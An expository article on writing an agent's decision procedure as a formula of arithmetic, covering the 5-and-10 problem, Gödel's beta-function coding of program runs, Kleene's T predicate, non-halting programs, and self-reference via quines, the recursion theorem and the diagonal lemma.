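# Writing an agent's decision procedure as a logical formula

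## What it means to write an agent as a formula

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, and its decision procedure is the rule it uses to choose. When the rule is a computer program, what the agent does is a mathematical fact about that program, as fixed as the value of 7 × 8, and a sentence of ordinary arithmetic can express it. Writing an agent as a formula means producing that sentence. The tools come from the mathematical logic of the 1930s. Decision theorists adopted them much later, for agents that have to reason about a world that includes themselves.

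A small example is enough to show the idea. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems such agents raise, use a choice between a 5 dollar note and a 10 dollar note, where all that counts is the money. A program A() returns 5 or 10, according to which note the agent takes. The empty brackets show that the program has no input. A second program, U(), stands for the world and returns the amount the agent receives:

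```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

U contains A, in the sense that a computer running U has to run A on the way. The agent has the text of both programs, and two kinds of sentence are useful to it:

- A() = 10
- if A() = 10, then U() = 10

The first statement describes an action. The second is an action conditional, which links an action to an outcome. To prove it, suppose A() = 10. Then the first line of U applies, and U returns 10. The proof doesn't depend on how A is defined. The same reasoning gives "if A() = 5, then U() = 5", and an agent that has proved both conditionals can compare the outcomes 10 and 5.

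A searches for proofs about U instead of running it because U runs A, so if A also ran U, neither would finish. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, noticed the same regress in programs that try to simulate each other. A could also avoid proofs by replacing every A() in U with 5, then with 10, and comparing the results. This works in the simple case, and Vladimir Slepnev, who proposed the proof-searching agent in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), conceded to a commenter that his method adds little there.

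The shortcut fails when the world depends on the agent less visibly. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) gives the example of a world that contains a predictor, a separate program B() whose text differs from the agent's but whose output is always the same. If U pays out according to B(), it contains no A() to cross out. But an agent that can prove A() = B() can still prove "if A() = 10, then U() = 10".

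Conditional probability has a different defect. An agent certain that it will not take the 10 gives that action probability zero, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that the expected payoff of taking it is then 0/0, which is undefined. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it has a truth value even when P is false. But this makes every conditional with a false "if" part true, and such conditionals can mislead. For an agent that takes the 5, for example, "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is true.

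### The logical vocabulary

The language of arithmetic has few symbols: 0, a stroke for "the next number", +, ×, =, brackets, variables, and logical words such as "not", "if" and "for every". The number 3 is written as 0 followed by three strokes. A formula is any grammatical expression of this language. "x + 2 = 5" is a formula with a free variable, and is neither true nor false until x has a value. A sentence is a formula with no free variables, such as "3 + 2 = 5" or "for some x, x + 2 = 5". "A() = 10" also counts as a sentence, although the language has no symbol A. It abbreviates a much longer sentence, which Fallenstein (2013) describes in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* as meaning that the agent's program halts and returns 10.

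An axiom is a sentence that a theory accepts without proof. Two standard axioms of arithmetic are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, for all x and y. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. The proof of 1 + 1 = 2 gets 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ from the second axiom and 0′ + 0 = 0′ from the first, then combines them into 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. A machine can check each step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as requiring an algorithm that decides what is an axiom and what is a legitimate step. An agent can therefore search for proofs by listing strings of symbols and checking each one.

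Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual theory for this work. It has a handful of axioms like the two above, plus induction: if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Without induction, the other axioms prove 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on, but not the general sentence "for every x, 0 + x = x". With induction, the proof of that sentence takes two lines. An agent needs such general sentences to reason about what a program does on every input or at every pass through a loop. PA has infinitely many axioms because it has an induction axiom for each formula, but checking whether a given sentence is an axiom is still routine.

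All this concerns numbers, but the agent reasons about programs and proofs. Gödel numbering connects the two by coding programs and proofs as numbers. The encyclopedia's supplement, *Gödel Numbering*, gives each symbol a number (1 for "0", 2 for the stroke "′", 5 for "=") and uses these numbers as exponents on successive primes, so "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factoring recovers the symbols mechanically. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which codes "0′", the numeral for 1. Programs and whole proofs are numbered similarly, so a claim about a program becomes a claim about a number.

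Here, a sentence is true if it holds in the standard model, which is the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms of PA also hold in other structures, called non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than every natural number. Whatever PA proves holds in all of these models.

The extra elements affect what a formula about a program means. For example, a program could search through all the proofs of PA and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, the program runs for ever. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA then cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the program runs for ever. The sentence "this program halts" is therefore true in some model of PA. The "number" that codes the finished run in that model is one of the extra elements, and it corresponds to no run a computer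 could carry out.

An agent's theory should at least be consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so an agent using one could find a proof that taking the 5 pays a million. Soundness is a stronger condition, which requires that everything the theory proves be true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories are unsound. For example, suppose PA is given a new axiom, the false sentence that the program of the last paragraph halts. The enlarged theory is still consistent if PA is, but an agent that relied on it would be wrong about that program. For claims about what a program returns, a restricted form of soundness is enough. "A() = 10" means that some number codes a finished run of A ending in 10, so the theory only has to be sound for sentences of this "some number" form.

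### The program, the formula and the mathematics around them

The program A, the sentence "A() = 10" and the statement that PA proves this sentence are three different things that are easy to confuse. The program takes time and memory to run and returns an output. The sentence is a string of symbols that is true or false, and writing it down does not run the program. PA is the object theory, the formal system in which the agent proves things. The statement that PA proves a sentence belongs to the metatheory, the ordinary mathematics in which people reason about PA and the agent.

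The 5-and-10 case shows why the separation is worth the trouble. Under Slepnev's rule, A goes through all proofs up to some fixed length, collects every conditional of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", and returns the action with the largest u. Does A return 10? Suppose that PA is consistent, and that the length limit leaves room for the short proof that taking the 10 yields 10. Now suppose A returned 5. PA could then prove A() = 5 and U() = 5 by writing out the run, so a proof that taking the 5 yields any other amount would make PA inconsistent. The largest figure for the 5 would be 5, the largest figure for the 10 would be at least 10, and the rule would have picked the 10. So A returns 10. (The details of the rule count for a lot. With a slightly different search, Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the 5.)

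In the discussion under Slepnev's post, one reader gave an argument of this kind for a related puzzle, and another wondered why the agent could not follow it too. If it could, it would know that it does not take the 5, could prove any payoff for taking it, and would go wrong. The second reader realized that the argument assumes PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. The argument is correct, but the agent's theory cannot reproduce it. PA does prove "A() = 10" with a longer proof that writes out the finished run line by line. That proof includes the entire search, so it is longer than any proof the search would consider. A therefore returns 10, and PA proves that it does, but A does not find a proof of this.

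Another commenter proposed giving the agent an axiom that it never takes the worse action. The reply was that the theory in which the agent looks for proofs should not include the rules that turn proofs into actions. An agent that can work out its own decision can produce spurious arguments for any action.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of players who can inspect each other's programs comes from game theory. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) suggested that if Turing machines (idealised computers) stand in for the players, they could begin a game by exchanging their Gödel numbers. Howard credits him with the image of players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. Howard applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. He wrote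 a BASIC program that recognises an exact copy of itself, so it can cooperate with the copy and defect against everything else. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, Binmore himself regarded cooperation in this game as irrational.

These programs compare texts and don't prove anything about behaviour. A group of writers on the internet forum LessWrong introduced the use of proofs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai treated the world as a program that calls the agent's code as a subroutine, and asked what would follow if the agent returned one output rather than another. He left that question to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" module. In August 2010 Slepnev replaced the module with a search for formal proofs, and treated the agent and the world as two deterministic programs that take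 no input.

A month later, Nesov addressed how an agent can control the output of U() when U() has no input and its output therefore cannot vary. His answer distinguishes what the programs fix from what the agent has managed to prove. The agent usually cannot infer in advance whether "A() = 10" is true, but by acting it settles whether the sentence is true, along with whatever follows from it. The agent can then work out how the world depends on it from the two programs, so the problem statement need not specify that dependence. I find no reason in the posts to think this is a full account of "could have done otherwise", and Slepnev limited his own claim to an agent's reasoning about itself, writing that the method fails when applied to another agent.

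In later work, the formula could replace the program altogether. Slepnev's slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* let A and U be sentences of PA. The truth value of A is the agent's yes-or-no decision, and that of U is whether the agent gets what it wants. LaVictoire and colleagues do the same for games, where an agent is a formula with one free variable. Substituting the opponent's Gödel number for the variable gives a sentence, and the agent cooperates if that sentence is true in the standard model and defects if it is false. This loses no generality, since a formula of arithmetic can represent any program.

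A formula that describes a program still differs from a formula that is the agent. A program may run forever, in which case "A() = 5" and "A() = 10" are both false. A sentence is always either true or false, so an agent that is a formula always acts, even when no computer could work out what it does. According to Slepnev's slides, the two approaches are equivalent if the programs can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence is provable, and "almost" equivalent if the programs search through proofs up to a fixed size.

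The work has a natural order. The first step is to write the program in arithmetic, because "A() = 10" is only an abbreviation until we have a formula Run(x, y, z) that holds when program x, given input y, halts with output z. Since A searches for proofs about itself, the formula must next refer to its own code and to provability, where Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove about its own proofs. We can then calculate what such an agent does and ask which rule for choosing among proved conditionals reliably takes the 10. An actual search has to stop, so we also need to bound the length of the proofs. The last step is to check the translation, because PA proves things about whatever program the formula describes, and an error in the encoding can make that a different program from the one on the machine.

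## Translating a program into arithmetic, step by step

Arithmetic can't express commands or the passage of time, so a formula about a program treats a run as a finished list of machine states. Each state is encoded as a number, and so is the whole list. The formula is true if some number encodes a list that starts from the input, follows the program at every step and ends with the output. Gödel introduced this method in the 1930s, and Stephen Kleene extended it to everything a machine can compute, including functions that are undefined for some inputs.

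The example in this section is a program that subtracts 2 until the value is below 2:

```
D(x):
    while x >= 2: x = x - 2
    return x
```

On input 5 the value goes 5, 3, 1, and D returns 1.

### States and steps

A state is whatever determines what the machine does next. For D, the current value is enough. We need a formula that holds when state t comes right after state s, and another that holds when the program stops at s:

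```
Step(s, t):   s = t + 2
Halt(s):      s = 0 or s = 1
```

Arithmetic has no minus sign, so we write t = s − 2 as "s = t + 2". This equation also expresses the loop's test, because no natural number t satisfies it when s is 0 or 1.

Most programs need more in their state, at least the line they have reached and the value of each variable. A pairing formula packs two numbers u and v into a single number p:

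2 × p = (u + v) × (u + v + 1) + 2 × v

Each pair gets a different p. For u = 2 and v = 5, the right side is 7 × 8 + 10 = 66, so p = 33. Packing p with a third number codes three numbers, and repeating this step codes longer lists.

To see what this involves, take a very simple machine with one register, which can only add 1, or test for 0 and otherwise subtract 1. On this machine D has four lines:

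1. If the register holds 0, go to line 4. Otherwise subtract 1 and go to line 2.
2. If the register holds 0, go to line 3. Otherwise subtract 1 and go to line 1.
3. Add 1 and go to line 4.
4. Halt.

A state is now a line number and a register value. The run on input 5 has eight states: (1, 5), (2, 4), (1, 3), (2, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1). The step formula becomes a list of cases joined by "or". One case is "the line is 1, the register is r + 1, the next line is 2 and the next register is r". A longer program has more cases, but the number is always finite. The three-state version of the run is enough for what follows.

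### A whole run as one number

In arithmetic, "for some x" ranges over numbers, not lists, so the list 5, 3, 1 also has to become a number. The prime-power code used earlier for formulas would give 2⁵ × 3³ × 5¹ = 4320. But the language has no symbol for powers, and the obvious definition of "2 to the power n" uses the list 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., which is circular because we are trying to define lists. Other codes have the same problem. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, recommends reading a string over an alphabet of k symbols as a number in base k. This is much more natural than Gödel's primes, but extracting a digit still requires powers of k.

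Gödel's solution was a code that needs only addition and multiplication to decode. His beta function takes two numbers, a and b, and returns the item at position i of a list:

β(a, b, i) = the remainder of a on division by 1 + (i + 1) × b

For the run of D, a = 1160 and b = 6 will do. The divisors at positions 0, 1 and 2 are 7, 13 and 19, and the remainders are the three states:

- 1160 = 165 × 7 + 5
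- 1160 = 89 × 13 + 3
- 1160 = 61 × 19 + 1

"r is the remainder when a is divided by m" can be written in arithmetic as "r is less than m, and a = q × m + r for some q." "r is less than m" can be written as "r + k′ = m for some k," where k′ is the successor of k, or k + 1.

We can find 1160 by starting with the numbers that leave remainder 5 when divided by 7 and remainder 3 when divided by 13. The smallest is 68, and the others follow at intervals of 7 × 13 = 91. The first that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 19 is 68 + 12 × 91 = 1160. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that such a search succeeds, whatever the remainders, as long as no two divisors have a common factor greater than 1.

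That is why the choice of b matters. Suppose a prime p divided the divisors at two positions i and j, with i the larger. Then p would divide their difference, (i − j) × b. It can't divide b, because 1 + (i + 1) × b leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any factor of b. So p would have to divide i − j. But if b is a multiple of every possible gap i − j, then p also divides b, which is a contradiction. A list of three items has gaps of 1 and 2, so any even b keeps the divisors free of common factors. The divisors must also be larger than the items. With b = 2 or b = 4, the first divisor is 3 or 5, and neither can leave a remainder of 5, so the smallest even b that works is 6. The same method gives an a and a b for any finite list.

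The code has two quirks. It isn't unique, since 7 × 13 × 19 = 1729 and therefore 1160 + 1729 = 2889 leaves the same three remainders. And the list never ends: the next divisor is 25, which gives a remainder of 10, although no state of D's run is 10. The formula therefore has to include the number of steps, n. D returns z on input y if there are numbers a, b and n such that:

- β(a, b, 0) = y
- for every i < n, β(a, b, i) = β(a, b, i + 1) + 2
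- β(a, b, n) = z
- z = 0 or z = 1

For the run on input 5, n is 2, and the second condition amounts to 5 = 3 + 2 and 3 = 1 + 2.

### One formula for every program

This formula works only for D because it contains D's instruction, "+ 2". The general formula Run(x, y, z) has a variable x for the program. A program is a finite list of instructions, and each instruction is a few numbers (its kind, the register it uses, the line to go to next), so the beta function can code programs as well as runs. The general step formula refers to the entry of x at the current line and has a case for each kind of instruction the machine allows, rather than for each instruction in one program. Since there are only a few kinds, a single formula covers all programs.

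Kleene's T predicate contains everything except the output. T(x, y, w) holds when w codes a complete halting run of program x on input y. If Out(w, z) means that z is the output in the last state of w, the definition is:

Run(x, y, z): for some w, T(x, y, w) and Out(w, z)

T is easy to check for given numbers. A machine decodes w, compares each state with the next, and inspects the last one. Every search inside T has a limit fixed by w, so the "for some w" in front is the only search without a limit. The agent A from the 5-and-10 problem takes no input, so we can set y to 0. "A() = 10" then abbreviates Run(a, 0, 10), with the numeral for A's code in place of a. (How a sentence names its program turns out to matter, and comes up again when we check the translation.)

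A run formula can also record inputs and results instead of machine states. Cartwright and McCarthy (1979), in *Recursive Programs as Functions in a First Order Theory*, worked with Lisp, a programming language whose basic data are lists, so they didn't need the beta function. Their formula uses a list of inputs and results in which each entry follows from the entries after it. For D on input 5, the list would be (5, 1), (3, 1), (1, 1). D returns 1 on 1 immediately, so it returns 1 on 3, so it returns 1 on 5. To define such lists, they needed one relation beyond the basic Lisp operations, "this list is a tail of that one". They also proved that some such addition is necessary, because a procedure can decide every sentence about the basic operations alone, but no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts on all inputs. Arithmetic needs multiplication for much the same reason,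 since Presburger showed in 1929 that a procedure can decide every sentence about addition alone.

Oberhoff defines functions without using runs. He starts with a few simple ones, such as addition, multiplication and a test for equality, and builds the rest by feeding one function into another or by searching for the least y that makes a function zero. Each construction has a short formula. But he also needs to know that these constructions can imitate recursion, and for this he relies on Gödel's 1931 paper. The standard proof uses the beta function to code lists, so his approach still depends on that coding indirectly.

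### What the theory proves when a program halts

Proving that a halting program halts takes very little of PA. Robinson arithmetic drops induction and has seven axioms: the basic facts about "the next number", + and ×, plus the axiom that every number except 0 comes right after another. Oberhoff notes that it can't prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y, but it can prove that D returns 1 on input 5. The proof gives the numbers 1160, 6 and 2 and works out the sums and products. Its only general claim is "for every i < 2", and Robinson arithmetic proves that a number below 2 is 0 or 1, which leaves two cases to check.

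The same method works for every halting run, however long. If program x halts on input y with output z, Robinson arithmetic and every stronger theory, including PA, prove Run(x, y, z). Logicians call this completeness for true halting statements. It justifies our earlier claim that PA proves "A() = 10" once A has returned 10.

The converse, that a program returns whatever the theory proves it returns, depends on the restricted form of soundness discussed earlier. Textbooks differ on whether to include it in the definition of representing a function. *Löb's Theorem in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024), a memo on proving such theorems in a proof-checking program, compares the definitions. The definition in Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey's textbook requires a proof of the right output only when there is an output, so a formula could meet it and still give a provable output for an input on which the program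 runs forever. The version that Bailitis takes as an axiom rules this out by also requiring the converse. The Run formula avoids the problem in PA, provided PA is sound, but not in the unsound theory described earlier, which has a false halting statement as an axiom.

Ruling out the wrong outputs takes more work. To refute the false statement "D returns 0 on input 5", a theory has to exclude all of the infinitely many choices of a, b and n. PA can do this because it proves that outputs are unique. Two halting runs of the same program on the same input start in the same state. If they agree after i steps, they agree after i + 1, because only one state can follow a given state. By induction they agree at every step, and they stop at the same point because no step leads out of a halting state. PA has already proved that D returns 1, so it also proves that D does not return 0.

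Robinson arithmetic has no induction, so it cannot carry out this proof. The usual remedy is to change the formula to require that w codes a halting run with output z and that no smaller number codes a halting run of the same program on the same input. Let w₀ be the least code for D's run on 5, and suppose some w meets the new condition with output 0. Robinson arithmetic proves that w is smaller than w₀, equal to it or larger. If w is smaller, it is one of finitely many particular numbers, and the theory proves that none of them codes a halting run. If w is larger, w₀ is a smaller code for a halting run, which the new condition forbids. So w equals w₀ and the output is 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is 0. Oberhoff uses this argument for each search for a least number to prove what he calls the Runtime Lemma, which states that the theory proves the true output and refutes every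 other.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, establish uniqueness another way. They study programs that read each other's code, and they checked their results in the proof assistant Lean. Instead of a coded run, they use an evaluator, which runs a program for as long as a given amount of "fuel" lasts. A program plays an action if the evaluator returns that action for some amount of fuel. Extra fuel never changes an answer the evaluator has already given. So if it returned "cooperate" with 50 units and "defect" with 80, it would have to return both with 80, which is impossible because the evaluator is deterministic.

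The T predicate needs no such remedy. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, sets out the two conditions that a computable relation satisfies in any theory at least as strong as Robinson arithmetic, and applies them to the relation "n codes a proof of m". If the relation holds between two numbers, the theory proves that it does, and if it doesn't hold, the theory proves that it doesn't. The T predicate, "w codes a halting run of x on y", is also computable, but "x halts on y" is not, because it involves an unlimited search for w.

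### Programs that never halt

PA can prove that some programs never halt. Suppose a program starts at 5 and adds 2 until the value is even. The starting value is odd, and adding 2 to an odd number gives an odd number, so by induction every value is odd and the program never halts.

Some other programs never halt, but the axioms can't prove it. An example is the earlier program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1. Cartwright and McCarthy built a similar program for their own Lisp axioms. Stronger axioms would prove that this program never halts, but would still miss others. To see why, suppose a sound theory proved every true statement of the form "program x never halts on input y". We could then run any program while searching for a proof that it never halts. Eventually the program would halt or we would find a proof, so we would know whether it halts. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure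 can do this for all programs.

Cartwright and McCarthy expected the "ordinary" facts about programs to be provable, just as the ordinary facts of number theory are provable even though the theory is incomplete. That seems right for a sorting routine, but it is less reassuring for an agent that searches for proofs, because claiming that such a search will never succeed can amount to claiming that a theory is consistent. Slepnev's agent avoids this particular difficulty because its search has a fixed length limit and always ends, so PA can prove the result.

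### Using the program's equation as an axiom

Proofs from the Run formula are laborious. The earlier proof of "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" took one line, but to prove it in terms of runs, we have to build a run of U around a run of A that ends in 10. We do this by copying A's states into the part of U that calls A and adding a few steps before and after. Since the run of A has unknown length, we need induction in PA to show that the copying works.

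A tempting shortcut is to treat the program text as an equation. D becomes a new function symbol, with the axiom

D(x) = x if x < 2, and D(x) = D(x − 2) otherwise.

Then D(5) = D(3) = D(1) = 1, and the number 1160 never appears. Cartwright and McCarthy wanted short formal proofs that a computer could check, and they translated programs in this way almost word for word. This translation works well for a program that always halts. By induction, D has a value for every x, and any two functions that satisfy the equation agree everywhere.

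The shortcut fails for programs that don't halt. Cartwright and McCarthy's example is a program called Runaway:

f(x) = f(x) + 1

To compute f(0), the machine must first compute f(0), so it never finishes. This makes the program useless but harmless, whereas adding its equation f(0) = f(0) + 1 to PA as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, because PA proves by induction that no number equals its own successor. The error comes from using a function symbol for the program. In standard logic, a function symbol stands for a total function, one with a value for every input, so writing "f(0)" already assumes that the program returns a number.

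The equation f(x) = f(x) + f(x) also describes a program that never halts, but adding it to PA as an axiom creates no contradiction that would reveal the problem. The only number equal to twice itself is 0, so PA with this axiom proves that f returns 0 on every input. An agent using the axiom would expect an output that the program never produces. By contrast, the equation f(x) = f(x), another of Cartwright and McCarthy's examples, is true of every function, so it gives no information about f.

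#### An explicit undefined value

Cartwright and McCarthy solve this by adding one object that isn't a number, written ⊥ and pronounced "bottom", as the value of a computation that never ends. They restrict the usual axioms of arithmetic to genuine numbers and add that n + ⊥ = ⊥ + n = ⊥. The Runaway equation is no longer contradictory. If f(x) were a number, it would equal its own successor, which is impossible, so f(x) = ⊥. This is correct because the computation never ends.

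The remedy complicates the theory. Familiar laws need exceptions. For example, 0 × x = 0 fails when x is ⊥. The theory also needs two kinds of equality. The ordinary equality of logic can hold between f(x) and ⊥, while the equality test that a program runs never finishes if either side never finishes. Without this distinction, someone could write a program that returns "true" if its own value is ⊥ and otherwise runs for ever. That would be a contradiction, because the program's value would be "true" if it were ⊥ and ⊥ if it were anything else. When the program uses its own kind of test, the test never finishes, so the program's value is ⊥ and there is no contradiction.

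Even with ⊥, an equation can have several solutions. For example, f(x) = f(x) + f(x) holds if f(x) is always 0, and also if it is always ⊥. Cartwright and McCarthy therefore add what they call a minimization schema, which selects the solution that is defined for the fewest inputs. It compares f with any function g. If applying the right side of the equation to g gives a function no more defined than g, then f is no more defined than g. In this example, if g is ⊥ everywhere, the condition holds because ⊥ + ⊥ = ⊥, so f is ⊥ everywhere too. The method depends on finding a suitable g, which Cartwright and McCarthy admit limits its use.

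They also describe an alternative similar to the fuel of Duclaux and colleagues. A modified program is allowed n recursive calls and returns ⊥ if it needs more. The original program halts if and only if some n is large enough, so halting is again expressed with "for some number", as in the Run formula.

The selected solution can still differ from what a machine does. Cartwright and McCarthy discuss a function due to Morris:

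m(x, y) = 0 if x = 0, and m(x, y) = m(x − 1, m(x, y)) otherwise.

Most Lisp systems evaluate a function's arguments before calling it. To find m(2, 1), such a system must evaluate m(1, m(2, 1)), so it starts on m(2, 1) again and never finishes. A system that evaluates arguments only when it needs them goes from m(2, 1) to m(1, …) to m(0, …) and returns 0, because it never uses the second argument. The least defined solution of the equation also has m(2, 1) = 0, so someone who reasons from the equation would wrongly expect most Lisp systems to return 0. To write a run formula, we have to choose an order of evaluation, because the step formula must specify the order in which the machine does things.

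#### A relation in place of a function

The other remedy is to replace the function f(x) with a relation F(x, z), meaning that the program returns z on input x. A relation can fail for every z, so the program need not have an output. The Runaway equation becomes the condition that F(x, z) holds if and only if F(x, u) holds for some u with z = u + 1. PA can now prove by induction that there is no output. The number 0 is not an output, because it is not u + 1 for any u, and if z is not an output, neither is z + 1.

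The relation Run(x, y, z) is defined from + and ×, not added as a new axiom, so it can't make PA inconsistent, whatever program we put in for x. At worst, PA fails to settle some sentences about the program.

If PA proves that a program halts on every input, as it does for D, then PA can still derive the program's equation from the Run formula and use it as freely as an axiom. It is dangerous to assume the equation before proving that the program halts.

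### What the translation assumes

Sentences such as "A() = 10" still treat A() as a term, the name of a number. Oberhoff expands them by the rule that a claim about A() means that A has exactly one output and the claim is true of that output. Under this rule, "A() = A()" is no longer trivial, because it means that A halts. Logicians also use a looser rule that leaves out "exactly one", but then equality is no longer transitive. A() = B() and B() = C() would not imply A() = C(), because the rule allows B to have two outputs.

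Negation also needs care, because "A() is not 10" could mean that A returns something other than 10, or only that A doesn't return 10, possibly because it returns nothing. Oberhoff adopts the first reading. The two agree for an agent that halts, but if the agent might not halt, a proof of the second, weaker reading doesn't show that it acts at all.

A formalization can hide the assumption that the agent A halts, for example by introducing a constant c for the agent's action and the axiom Run(a, 0, c). That axiom asserts that A halts, so if PA can prove that A runs forever, we have the same problem as with the Runaway equation. Duclaux and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and consider only sets of programs in which each one halts when run against any other. Two programs that simulate each other can easily violate this condition. In the 5-and-10 problem, A's length limit ensures that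 A halts, but "U() = 10" also requires every other program that U calls to halt.

The proof that outputs are unique assumes that each step is deterministic. If a machine tosses coins, more than one state can follow a given state, so the same program and input can produce different outputs. Including the toss results in the input restores uniqueness, but the agent then has to reason about an input it doesn't know.

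Proofs are harder when the input is unknown. Completeness for halting statements covers only particular numbers. It guarantees a proof that D returns 1 on 5, a proof that D returns 0 on 8, and so on for each input, but not a proof of the single sentence "for every y, D returns 0 or 1". Proving that sentence requires induction on y, which PA has. For some other programs that halt on every input, PA proves each case but not the general sentence. One such program checks whether its input codes a PA proof of 0 = 1 and answers "no" if it doesn't. Assuming PA is consistent, PA proves that the answer is "no" for each number separately but can't prove that it is always "no".

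Finally, x has to stay the same throughout the run. If a machine overwrites its own instructions, its program must be part of the state, where each step can change it. If the machine is also physical, the theory needs axioms about the hardware too.

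## Letting the formula refer to its own code and its own proofs

To search for a proof of "if A() = 10, then U() = 10", an agent must be able to write that sentence. The full sentence contains Run(a, 0, 10), where a is the code number of the agent's own program. So the program seems to need its own code number inside it, but that number depends on the whole program, including the number itself.

A text cannot contain its own code number written out as a numeral, because the numeral would be longer than the text. In the language of arithmetic, the numeral for *a* is 0 followed by *a* strokes, so it has *a* + 1 symbols. Under the prime-power code, each symbol in a text at least doubles the text's code number, so the code number is always larger than the number of symbols.

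But a text can contain instructions for computing a number too long to write in it. Kleene's recursion theorem provides such instructions for programs, and the diagonal lemma does so for sentences.

### Programs that reconstruct their own source

Anyone who follows this instruction produces a copy of it:

> Write the quoted words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the quoted words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

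The same words occur once as a command and once as material to copy. Programs that print their own text, known as quines, use this trick. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, give one in the programming language Python:

```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

T is a template for the whole program, with %s marking where the template itself belongs. The last line replaces %s with repr(T), which is T in quotation marks. Inside the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single %. A program could also open its own file and print the contents, but then it would depend on the machine to supply the right file.

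An agent needs to do more with its own code than print it, and the recursion theorem shows that a program can use its own code in any computable way. The theorem applies to any program f that takes two inputs, x and y, and treats x as the code of a program. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) calls f a "blueprint", because it specifies what a program should do with its own code. For any such f, there is a program e that returns, on every input y, whatever f returns when given e's code and y.

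The proof needs a procedure fix(p, x), which takes the code of a two-input program p and returns the code of a one-input program that runs p with x as its first input. This is only text editing. The rest takes three steps:

1. Let g be the program that, on inputs x and y, computes fix(x, x) and then runs f on the result and y.
2. Let c be the code of g, and let e be fix(c, c).
3. On input y, e runs g on c and y. So g runs f on fix(c, c) and y, and fix(c, c) is e.

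*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives several uses of the theorem. If f returns x, then e prints its own text. If f returns 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise, then e recognises its own text, as Howard's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma had to. The theorem can also replace recursion. Let f return 1 if y is 0, and otherwise run x on y − 1 and multiply the result by y. Then e computes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 on input 3, although f never calls itself. Turing machines have no command for recursion, so without the theorem it isn't obvious that they can do this.

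For the proof-searching agent, f uses x to construct the sentence "if Run(x, 0, 10), then U() = 10" and then searches for a proof of it. U's text contains the agent, so f can store that text with a hole and fill the hole with x. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a 2015 tutorial on such agents, uses quining in this way so that the sentences the agent tries to prove can refer to A and U.

### The diagonal lemma

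An agent that is itself a formula has no running program to reconstruct its text, so the sentence has to do the work. We write ⌜G⌝ for the numeral of G's Gödel number, and ↔ for "if and only if". The diagonal lemma states that for any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence G such that PA proves

G ↔ F(⌜G⌝)

The proof uses a substitution function, diag. It takes the code of a formula with one free variable and replaces the variable with the numeral for that same code. If "x > 7" had the code 100, for example, diag(100) would be the code of "100 > 7". A machine can compute diag, so some formula Diag(u, v) expresses "diag(u) = v", and PA proves that each u has exactly one such v. The proof in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) then runs as follows:

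1. Let B(x) be the formula "for some v, Diag(x, v) and F(v)".
2. Let b be the code of B(x), and let G be the sentence B(b).
3. G comes from putting the numeral for b into the formula with code b, so diag(b) is the code of G.
4. PA can check this calculation, so it proves that the only v with Diag(b, v) is ⌜G⌝. Therefore it proves that B(b) holds if and only if F(⌜G⌝) does, and B(b) is G.

*The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* treats Gödel numbers as names, so that G results from putting an expression's name into that same expression. The recursion theorem does the same with programs, where fix(x, x) corresponds to diag, g to B and e to G. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* treats the diagonal lemma and the recursion theorem as cases of one pattern. The proof of the diagonal lemma doesn't need induction, because it uses the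 value of diag only at the number b. Bailitis (2024) proves the lemma in Robinson arithmetic in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*.

G and F(⌜G⌝) are different strings of symbols. PA proves them equivalent, and that is all "G refers to itself" means.

The equivalence may also have several solutions with different truth values. Suppose F(x) is "x < 3000". The true sentence "0 = 0" has code 2430, which is less than 3000, so both sides of the equivalence are true. The false sentence "0 = 0′" has code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070, so both sides are false. PA proves the equivalence in each case. Someone who specifies an agent only by "A ↔ F(⌜A⌝)" may therefore not have determined what the agent does. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives similar warnings about fixed points in general, whose existence and uniqueness are separate questions.

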